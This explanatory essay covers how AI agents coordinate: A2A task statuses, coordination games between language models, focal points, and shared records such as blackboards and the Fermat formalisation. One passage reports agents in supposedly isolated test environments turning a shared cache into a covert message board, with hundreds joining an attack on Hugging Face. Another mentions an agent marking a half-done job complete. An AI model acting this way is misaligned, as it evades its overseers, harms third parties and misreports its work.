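In one of the specification's examples, a client sends the text "Book me a flight", and the server creates a task with an identifier. The task's status is `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` once the server has acknowledged it and `TASK_STATE_WORKING` while the agent is working on it. The request doesn't include the route, so the agent changes the status to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a question about where the user wants to fly from and to. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task's identifier so the server can match the answer to the request.

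The example stops there, but under the remaining rules it could continue as follows. The status returns to `WORKING`. If the agent needs permission to charge a card, it can switch to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and wait again. Once it has bought the ticket, it attaches the itinerary as an artifact and sets the status to `COMPLETED`. If the client then messages the same task to ask for an aisle seat, it gets an error, because a finished task accepts no more messages. The client has to open a new task, and can reuse the context identifier so that the agent can link the request to the booking.

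The client may miss some of these steps because, by default, its first call returns only when the task finishes or needs something. Here, it would receive nothing until the question about the route. To follow the task more closely, the client can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open, or give the server an address for notifications. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages permanently, and the specification warns against relying on messages for critical information. Results belong in artifacts, which the client can fetch again with the rest of the task. The task object is therefore a small shared record that the server writes and the client reads.

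Cohen and Levesque's three reasons for ending a joint goal have rough counterparts in A2A. An agent that has achieved the goal reports `COMPLETED`, one that finds it impossible reports `FAILED` or `REJECTED`, and a client that no longer wants the flight can ask the server to cancel. But the protocol only connects a client and a server, so if a second agent is booking a hotel for the same trip, A2A doesn't require anyone to tell it that the flight booking has failed.

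### What a status word settles

A standard status word lets ordinary software decide what to do next without interpreting prose. For example, a client can stop waiting when the status is `COMPLETED` and prompt the user when it is `INPUT_REQUIRED`. However, the status word omits most of what a partner would want to know.

| Status | What the word settles | What it leaves to text or artifacts |
|---|---|---|
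| `WORKING` | The task is active. | How far the agent has got and what it plans to do next |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent can't go on without more information. | Which information, and why |
| `COMPLETED` | The agent considers the task successful and will accept no more messages about it. | What it did, and whether that matches the request |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error. | The cause, and whether trying again could help |
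| `REJECTED` | The agent has decided not to do the task. | The reason |
| `CANCELED` | The task stopped before completion. | Which steps had already taken effect |

The last row could matter a great deal to the agent booking the hotel. A cancelled task has the same status whether it left no trace or left a non-refundable ticket, and the message that could explain the difference is an optional field.

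`COMPLETED` is also only the agent's own judgment. The agent that delivered one of its two promised settings and marked the job as done could have sent a valid A2A status. The protocol gives the client a place to look for the result, but someone still has to check it.

Even the spelling of a status word can change between versions of a protocol. A developer's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists the status words that version 1.0 of A2A replaced, such as `completed`, which is now `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. A program that looks only for the old word would not detect that a task had finished under the new version. A2A handles this by having clients send their version number with every request, and a missing number means 0.3. If the server doesn't support the version, it returns an error, which is better than letting the client misread the status.

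### Valid form, wrong meaning

A schema is a machine-checkable description of which fields a message must have and what type of value goes in each. It can catch a missing default, or a default of "maybe" in a field that must be true or false. It can't catch `case_sensitive=True` when the right value is `False`, because both have the correct type.

The same problem can arise with a number that both sides read correctly. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can differ by team and region, so an agent might return a count that is valid under the sales team's definition to someone who wanted the finance team's. Eon's engineers found that A2A had no dedicated field for the user's identity, so they put it in the context identifier. The answering agent then applies the definitions for that user's role. This works because Eon controls both agents. Version 1.0 of A2A discourages clients from making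 up context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them.

FIPA's `ontology` field was meant to resolve this kind of ambiguity, but it only helps if someone has written the ontology and both agents implement it. A2A's closest equivalent is an extension, a named set of extra fields that an agent lists on its card. For example, an extension for locations can specify that a position consists of a latitude and a longitude. Developers have to agree on a separate extension for each subject, and agents still use free text for anything no extension covers.

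Language models also make fixed formats less reliable. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that older theories of communicating programs assumed messages of known types, whereas a model's message is a string of text that fits the expected schema only approximately, and only most of the time. They attribute many cases where multi-agent systems fail to check results to this loose fit.

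Developers can largely ensure that messages follow the required format. With constrained decoding, the software that runs a model blocks any text that would break the schema, so any message the model finishes is valid. Software can also check messages on arrival. Ghumare explains that under version 1.0 of A2A, an agent gets an error if it sends a status update before creating the task. Earlier versions accepted such updates. Neither method ensures that the contents are true. Constrained decoding may even hide uncertainty, since a model that must output true or false can't report that it doesn't know unless the schema provides a way to do so.

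Language models also make formats less necessary in some places. A FIPA agent without the right ontology could not use a message's content, but a language model can read "leave case sensitivity off, like the sibling function" and act on it. This flexibility is useful for questions and explanations that no designer foresaw, but risky for values that must be exact, because the receiving model will usually find some interpretation and may not indicate that it guessed.

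Small misreadings can also add up. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe how messages can change meaning over several rounds of exchange without an obvious error at any single step. They take this observation from Acharya (2026) as a premise, and their own experiment, which scores forecasts on 100 prediction markets, does not measure the rate of drift. Even a low rate would matter. If ten agents each restate an instruction in turn, and each restatement independently preserves the meaning with probability 0.95, the instruction survives intact with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For example, "under $500 if possible" might become "under $500" and then "no flights available". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list misinterpretation, loss of information and circular conversations among the main communication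 failures between agents.

Agents can limit drift by passing on the original request instead of a paraphrase. An A2A message can include the identifiers of earlier tasks, and an agent with access to those tasks can look up what the client first asked for. Exact values such as prices, dates and defaults can go in typed fields, which agents can copy without rewording, and reasons and doubts can go in free text.

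A report is also easier to check if it includes its source. Eon's engineers considered the lack of a source the biggest gap they found in A2A, and they wrote an extension to include it. Their example is an answer that tasks succeeded 41,203 times in a week, which a second person can't check without knowing where the number came from. A source field might have helped the `groupby` agents too. To fill it in, agent 2 would have needed a message or a line of an assignment that set the default to `True`, and agent 1 could have compared the claim with its own assignment. A model could still invent a plausible source, so the field is only useful if the receiver can open what it refers to.

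## What happens when agents share a channel but no agreed meaning?

After opening a report and checking its source, a receiver still needs to know what the signals in it mean. Developers who build both agents can settle that in advance, but agents from different developers may first meet during the task, with a working channel and no agreed code. Researchers call success under these conditions zero-shot coordination. In the two-bit task, agents without a shared code could only guess. The Cat and Dog game used by Hayler and colleagues adds a way to avoid guessing, but it carries a penalty.

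### When is a signal worth the risk?

In the full rules, Alice can end the game at once instead of using the light or removing the wall, and Bob can decline to guess the animal. They share all the points.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall (−5) | Names the animal he sees (+10) | 5 |
| Uses the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
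| Uses the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

Leaving the light off counts as using it, because Bob can read a dark bulb as a signal too.

Suppose Bob will guess, and let $q$ be the probability that he reads the light as Alice meant it. The pair's expected score is then

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10.$$

Removing the wall gives 5 for certain, so the light is the better choice only if $20q - 10 > 5$, or $q > 0.75$. For strangers with no reason to favour either code, $q = 1/2$. The light's average payoff is then 0, so they would do better to end the game immediately.

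Once Alice has used the light, the wall is no longer an option, so Bob should guess rather than decline whenever $q > 0.525$. If both players are 60% sure of the code, Alice shouldn't signal, but if she does, Bob should guess. He can limit the loss from a bad signal, but he can't recover the 5 points Alice gave up.

### How the models played

Hayler and colleagues tested text agents, which choose each move during play, and code agents, which write a program for both roles, Alice and Bob, beforehand. The researchers can then pair one program's Alice with another's Bob. The prompts told both kinds of agent to aim for high scores with independently made partners.

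Alice and Bob scored very well when they came from the same program, averaging 9.75 points across five models. The average fell to 2.41 when they came from programs that the same model had written in separate runs, and to −0.51 when the programs came from different models. The drop was extreme for Claude Opus 4.5, whose programs averaged 9.17 on their own but −7.50 with one another, though the second figure comes from only three pairs. Its programs evidently didn't all use the same signaling code.

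The programs often reached opposite codes through equally logical reasoning. Many listed cat before dog and on before off, then matched the two lists in order, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which put off first and made "off" mean cat.

Text agents had similar trouble. Over 100 games with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. In the failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini, as Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better and that removing the wall would be "very safe". It still tried for the 10 points, pairing switching on the light with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that a deliberately lit bulb was an active warning and so naturally meant a dog. Its written reasons didn't mention the option of declining to guess. A clever agent can find a reasonable argument for either code, so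 its own argument is weak evidence of what a partner will do.

Some signals carried no information. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, playing Alice, consistently switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking took "on" to mean cat. Two copies of it would therefore be right only when the animal was a cat, and their average score would be zero. Lowe and colleagues had found the opposite failure, in which agents sent informative signals that their partners ignored.

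In a later test of four text agents, two of them newer models, the 12 pairings of different models averaged about 2.9 points, though each pairing played only five games. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best as Alice, scoring exactly 5 with every partner, which is what a pair gets for removing the wall. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) also found that models from different families coordinated less well than copies of one model.

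### The same game in other words

An agent that worked only from the payoffs would play the same way if someone renamed the moves. Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, and separately translated the whole game into German. GPT models removed the wall more often with the coloured lights. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two smaller models that had almost always removed it, did so less often. Qwen3-14B also became more likely to end the game at once, especially in German.

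Translation can even reverse a code. An agent that sorts the animals alphabetically puts cat before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents could apply the same rule to the English and German versions of one website and reach opposite conclusions.

A third variation told each agent that its partner was an identical copy of itself, which should have let a model with a stable habit rely on its partner sharing it. GPT-5.2 took more risks, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. But it now switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think chose the safe option only about half the time, down from over 95%.

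### Failures in seven of nine tasks

Cat and Dog is one of nine small tasks that Hayler and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as text agents. Each model played with a copy of itself, so differences between models can't explain the results. In seven tasks, the pairs failed in 4% to 53% of games, depending on the model and the task. Hayler and colleagues expected failure rates close to zero because the tasks are so simple, so even the lower rates count as poor results. The pairs came close to zero only in the other two tasks, which were passing each other in a narrow tunnel and repeatedly trying to choose the same lever.

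One of the seven tasks involves a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn. One agent has to let the other go first, and nothing in the game favors either order. The agents can see each other's positions but have no rule for deciding which one goes first.

Agents can agree on the literal meaning of a message and still misunderstand it if they don't share a rule about what it implies. This happened in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, and a hint tells a player which of their cards have a particular number or colour. In a simplified version, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a red 1 that GPT-5.2 had just drawn. The hint was also true of an older yellow 1, which was useless because the pair had already played a yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would only point out playable cards, so it played the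 older card. That used up the team's only life, and the game ended with a score of zero.

Agents do much better when a signal resembles the thing it stands for. In the game Hint–Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate which of its partner's cards is the target, for example by matching a feature. Four models playing as text agents won every game in three of the four scenarios and 92% of games in the hardest, which required combining two kinds of inference. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, the signal is a light, which resembles neither animal.

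### Larger models and longer reasoning

More reasoning sometimes made models play worse. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in Cat and Dog at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast also did best at low effort, but its scores varied too much for the difference to be strong evidence. Hayler and colleagues found that these models hallucinated a shared convention more often at higher effort.

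Newer models improved with more effort, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. Size did not reliably predict performance either, since Qwen3-14B outplayed the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

A possible explanation is that extra reasoning in this game helps when it leads an agent to notice that $q$ is close to 1/2, but not when it supplies a more persuasive case for one of the codes.

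### Planning for a partner with different labels

Other-play is a training method that discourages arbitrary codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, the players can only choose at random, and they match a tenth of the time. If one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1, players who choose at random among the nine earn about 0.11 points on average. They earn 0.9 by both choosing the lever that is worth less, which they can do without prior agreement because it is the only one they can both single out.

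Ordinary self-play never finds this answer. An agent that trains with itself can settle on any of the levers that pay 1 and always match. Other-play prevents this by training the agent with a partner whose labels someone has shuffled:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected score, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Cat and Dog, one relabelling swaps the two animals. A code that scores 10 with the original labels scores −10 after the swap, so it averages zero. Removing the wall scores 5 either way.

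Hu and colleagues applied the method to full Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25, by shuffling the colours of the cards. They also tried adding a second training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable.

| Training | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
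| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column barely predict the differences in the second. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play also helped when agents played with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by all three methods and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

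Other-play requires designers to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it blocks only codes that those relabellings would disrupt. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code, so the training didn't block it.

### A definition in the prompt

People who deploy a language model often can't retrain it, so Hayler and colleagues put a similar principle in the prompt. They give both agents the same "coordination-friendly definition", under which they should reject any plan that depends on choosing between equivalent codes or on which of two interchangeable players takes which role.

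The definition worked very well in Cat and Dog, where all 16 pairings of four text agents, including each model with itself, scored exactly 5. When the agents were given worked examples from other games instead, four pairings scored below 5. For code agents from different models, the definition raised the average score from −0.51 to 4.46. It reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2 as text agents. It did little for code agents in most tasks other than Cat and Dog.

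The definition also made agents too cautious. One task is like ten rounds of Cat and Dog with the same partner, so the agents have time to learn each other's code. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Their failure rate still fell to zero, because Hayler and colleagues counted only games scoring 49.5 or less as failures. On the fragile bridge, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30%, as agents waited for each other to go first.

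The definition can even lead agents to abandon a code they share. In another task, the first player sees a card numbered 1 or 2 and can signal it by playing A or C, or take a safe option worth 8 points. Code agents from different models averaged 9.53, largely because they independently matched A with 1 and C with 2. Because the reverse code would have worked equally well, the definition discouraged the use of this one, and the average dropped to 7.10.

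Hayler and colleagues also had a language model revise the definition repeatedly, keeping versions that improved scores between separately written programs. The resulting definition was about a third as long as the original and included advice to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It raised Grok 4.1 Fast's scores as a text agent more than the handwritten version did.

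A shared definition is an agreement made in advance, so using one doesn't show that agents can coordinate without prior agreement. But developers can agree on it once, without knowing which tasks their agents will face. In Cat and Dog, Alice can also benefit from it on her own, because removing the wall works with any partner who names the animal he sees.

### Agreeing without messages

Agents sometimes make the same choice without communicating or agreeing beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. Matching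 A with 1 was a focal point for the code agents.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) represents this idea with a salience function $S(e)$, which measures how much each possible agreement $e$ stands out to a player. The focal point is the $e$ with the highest value. If two players have different salience functions, they may choose different agreements even when the choice seems obvious to each of them. Hayler and colleagues created this conflict with a game in which one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff.

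Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told simply to pick an answer, the main group of models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed when the task was to guess a partner's answer or to coordinate, and people then did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that much of the models' agreement came from giving similar answers even when they weren't trying to match, while people adjusted their answers once matching mattered.

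On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured central options, whereas people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to human level or above. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

### Matching is easier than differing

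Focal points help agents make the same choice, but many tasks require different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks of both kinds. Each agent knew that its partner ran the same model, and the agents moved once, at the same time, without exchanging messages. Their results were compared with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A score of 0 means the agents matched the lowest-scoring equilibrium in which they use the same strategy, 1 means they achieved the best joint result, and −1 means they got the worst.

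Suppose two players earn 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each expects to earn 1.2. Two copies of a model that favours A would earn 3 and 2, so even the copy that earns 2 does better than it would by choosing at random.

The same habit is harmful when the agents need to differ. Suppose there are two actions and both agents choose the first with probability $p$. They differ with probability

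$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac12,$$

and a model that always chooses its favourite never differs from its copy. Three of Google's smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices, though they scored above zero in games that rewarded matching.

The two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even when the agents had to choose different actions. Identical agents in identical positions couldn't score that high, so the model presumably used some difference between the positions, such as being Player 1 or Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test these two models in larger groups because it was too expensive. The open models mostly fell below the benchmark when four to six agents each had three actions to choose from.

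Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in a software project. Thirty agents running the same model came online at the same time to build a game. When they created branches in the code repository, 18 of them chose the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. The chance that two agents picked at random from the group had both chosen it is

$$\frac{18 \times 17}{30 \times 29} \approx 35\%,$$

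which is remarkable given how many names were possible. In a test of focal points, this would count as a success. But agents working separately need different branch names, so here it was a collision. The agents had a dependency in Malone and Crowston's sense, a common set of names, and their similarity did nothing to manage it. One agent could have kept the name if the other 17 had learned that it was taken before choosing their own.

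## How does a shared record let many agents work together?

With a shared record, an agent writes a fact down once and others look it up when they need it. The writer doesn't have to know who the readers are, or whether there are any. For example, the first agent to create a branch called `mvp-game-loop` could have announced the name in a message, but the message would have had to reach 29 other agents, and any agent that joined later would have missed it.

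### Blackboards, tuple spaces and termites

Computer scientists have used shared records this way since the 1970s. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for syllables, words and phrases. Each module responded to changes in a common data structure, the blackboard, by adding guesses with confidence ratings, and never called another module directly. One module could build words from guesses about syllables, another could use those words to predict the next word, and a third could check that prediction against the sound.

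Linda, a system David Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero developed in the 1980s, reduced the idea to a few operations on a "tuple space", a pool of short records such as `("task", 17)`. A program can add a record, copy one that matches a pattern, or remove one that matches. Only one program can remove a given record, so a program can claim a job by removing its record.

Termites build a nest without sending each other messages. Each one tends to drop its pellet of mud where others have dropped theirs. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through the traces that actions leave in a shared medium. A trace can inform others even if whoever left it did not intend it to.

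AI agents have already used a shared record to work together outside the laboratory. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026, when agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments noticed one another's activity in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of the cache into a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

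### One run, step by step

That incident led Abrahamsson and colleagues to test whether agents would use one another's work without being told that other agents were present. They ran the experiment with four agents and a shared store of named values. The prompt described the store as a place to save intermediate work. At each step, an agent could list the names in the store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The list did not show the entries' values or authors.

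Agents 0 and 2 in the run below, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are the pair that had to multiply their two digit sums.

| Time | Agent 0, given 861298 | Agent 2, given 659838 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:23:32–39 | Lists the store and finds it empty | Lists the store and finds it empty |
| 21:24:14–17 | Saves `C_B` = 34 | Saves `C_A` = 39 |
| 21:24:50–59 | Lists again and sees `C_B`, `eighth_term` and `C_A` | Lists again and sees the same names |
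| 21:25:28–34 | Reads `C_A` and gets 39 | Reads `C_B` and gets 34 |
| 21:25:57–21:26:01 | Lists once more | Lists once more |
| 21:26:22–24 | Submits 34 × 39 = 1,326 | Submits 1,326 |

The exchange took less than three minutes, and neither agent addressed the other. Agent 0 explained its first entry by noting that `C_A` was missing, so it would save the result it had. That reads like a note to itself, and the private-store test supports this. When each agent had a store that no other agent could see, GPT-6 Astra's agents still saved their halves in all 50 runs. Joint success fell from nearly every run to none in both the original experiment and the second researcher's version.

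The fall to zero was bound to happen because the researchers designed the task so that neither agent could finish it alone. The result therefore shows that the store carried the missing information, but not that agents need a shared store for tasks in which they could infer or do without each other's results.

Deleting the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from a sentence in the prompt had a much less predictable effect. The number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 in 50 to 1 in 50, in both versions of the experiment. Every agent looked at the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and partners typically saved their halves one step later, so an agent had to look again to see its partner's half. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents looked again after their partner had written (97 in the second version), but without it none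 did. Agents without the instruction also wrote less, saving at least one half of the problem in only 28 runs of the first version and 23 of the second.

Some models seldom saved anything to the shared store. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents with a half to share saved it in 9 of 50 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never did in 100 runs. But both models could use shared results. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, Gemini pairs succeeded in all 50 runs and Claude pairs in 48. Across all the models, once a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, it went on to read the entry in 493 of 501 runs.

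The task texts supplied the names `C_A` and `C_B`, which gave agents a shared way to recognise the right entry. The second researcher also tried a wording that invited agents to choose their own names for saved values. GPT-5 nano often picked `calc` or `temp`. Its agents read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs, but mostly by accident, when an agent returned to its own entry after another had overwritten it. None of its pairs succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in 13 of 50 runs with the new wording, although a lower reasoning setting may explain part of that drop.

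### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem

The stores in this experiment held a handful of entries, but agents at Anthropic have worked from records with tens of thousands. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so a computer can check it.

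Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with AI agents failed. According to its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University.

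*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where each theorem has a card containing a description in ordinary language, the definitions it relies on and a formal statement in Lean. Nobody can change the formal statement once it is published. An agent that can't prove a theorem can instead show that it follows from several smaller statements, which become cards for other agents to work on. The cards form a graph where agents can look up unproved statements that are ready to attempt.

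Prove2Me keeps each statement in a separate file from its proof, so an agent can build on a theorem as soon as someone has stated it, even if nobody has proved it yet. In an ordinary code repository, a change to one module forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with one another. Large projects then have to put all changes through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

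The "proved" status on a card is also more dependable than the `COMPLETED` status in A2A, which an agent assigns on its own judgment. A card becomes "proved" only after Lean accepts a proof that matches the statement, so other agents can act on it at once without redoing the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records an example from the fifth day. The platform marked an important theorem of Barry Mazur's as proved at 9:40 pm, and about three minutes later, three agents noted the change within 25 seconds of one another.

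Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were judged faithful to the original mathematics. For the most important statements on the platform, one agent translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and a person compares the translation with the original. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others worked on it, and caught several false ones.

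In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with more agents and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because in earlier runs a single machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power at around 100 agents. The agents shared Lean files through Git, which tracks versions of files. They used a Postgres (SQL) database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

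| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | A research model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of statements | Git repository and SQL database |
| Mathematical starting point | One-line statement of the theorem, plus existing libraries | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the first run |
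| Human direction | Occasional comments on priorities | None during the run, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean | One-third of the tokens and one-seventh of the lines |

The second run shows that a capable team can organise a very large project with general-purpose tools. It doesn't show that the database was better than the graph, because the agents also used a newer model and had a list of milestones that the first team had to work out for itself. The prompt now contained some of the structure that Prove2Me had provided.

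Anthropic reports no run without a shared record, so its results don't show how far 1,000 agents would have got with messages alone. The failed attempts don't show this either, because moving to Prove2Me gave the agents faster compilation and a way to search for existing results as well as a record of the project's state. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a more direct comparison from CodeR, a multi-agent system that fixes software bugs. CodeR resolved 22% of its test problems with a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and 10% without it.

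### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

The benefit of a shared record is harder to measure when work divides into independent parts. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

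With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Within the core directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Overall, the forum group used fewer, about 100,000 compared with 310,000, but roughly half of its findings came from code outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no instructions to look.

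The forum may also have helped in other ways, since its agents built tools, specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, and could move to wherever the search was going well. However, the independent agents found nine vulnerabilities that the forum group missed, and the two groups had only 12 in common. To separate the effect of the forum from the effect of choosing freely where to search, Anthropic would need a third group that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

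A shared record can also replace the main agent that usually hands out work and waits for sub-agents to report. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao and Mirhoseini, 2026) tests this with DeLM, a system in which agents claim tasks from a common queue and post findings that every other agent can see. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, DeLM scored up to 10.5 percentage points above the strongest alternative at about half the cost per task.

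### Two agents, one budget

In the vulnerability search, an agent that read an outdated post might waste some effort, but it wouldn't break other agents' work. Shared records become riskier when agents act on entries that others are changing. Suppose two agents share a $1,000 budget, and one is booking a flight while the other books a hotel.

| Step | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Budget in the record |
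|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $1,000 | | $1,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | Books a $600 flight and writes $400 | | $400 |
| 4 | | Books a $500 room and writes $500 | $500 |

At step 4 the hotel agent relies on a stale read, a value that was right when the agent read it but has since changed. Its new total then overwrites the flight agent's entry, an error called a lost update. Although both agents did their sums correctly, the record now shows $500 left when they have overspent by $100.

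One remedy is for an agent to lock whatever it needs, so that no other agent can use it until the lock is released. This can lead to deadlock, in which each agent waits forever for something the other has locked. For example, if the flight agent and the hotel agent each need both the budget and the trip calendar, the flight agent might lock the budget and wait for the calendar while the hotel agent locks the calendar and waits for the budget.

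Database designers have dealt with these faults for decades. Yang and colleagues point out that language models make them more likely, because a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it, while the action itself usually takes milliseconds. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) draws the same parallel with older computer systems, but notes that agents also communicate in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than a fixed protocol.

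*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a stale read on a live computer cluster. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one service at its current version. A listed the services before the trial copy existed. B read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version.

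If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the good version. Giving each agent its own files to edit, a common practice, would not have prevented the error, because the agents never wrote to the same object. B needed to know that the version it had read was about to change, or to learn afterwards that it had changed.

### Claims, versions and merges

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a single unit. The strictest setting, serialisability, requires the result to be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. The hotel agent would then have seen either $1,000 with no flight booked, or $400. Zhang and colleagues chose a SQL database for the 1,000 agents partly because its transactions could handle that many agents writing at once.

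Agents can also avoid conflicts by claiming work before they start. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task.

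This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass. It failed when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler and using each agent's version of the new compiler on a different random selection, so the agents hit different bugs. Claims can stop agents from choosing the same task, but someone first has to divide the work into tasks that don't overlap.

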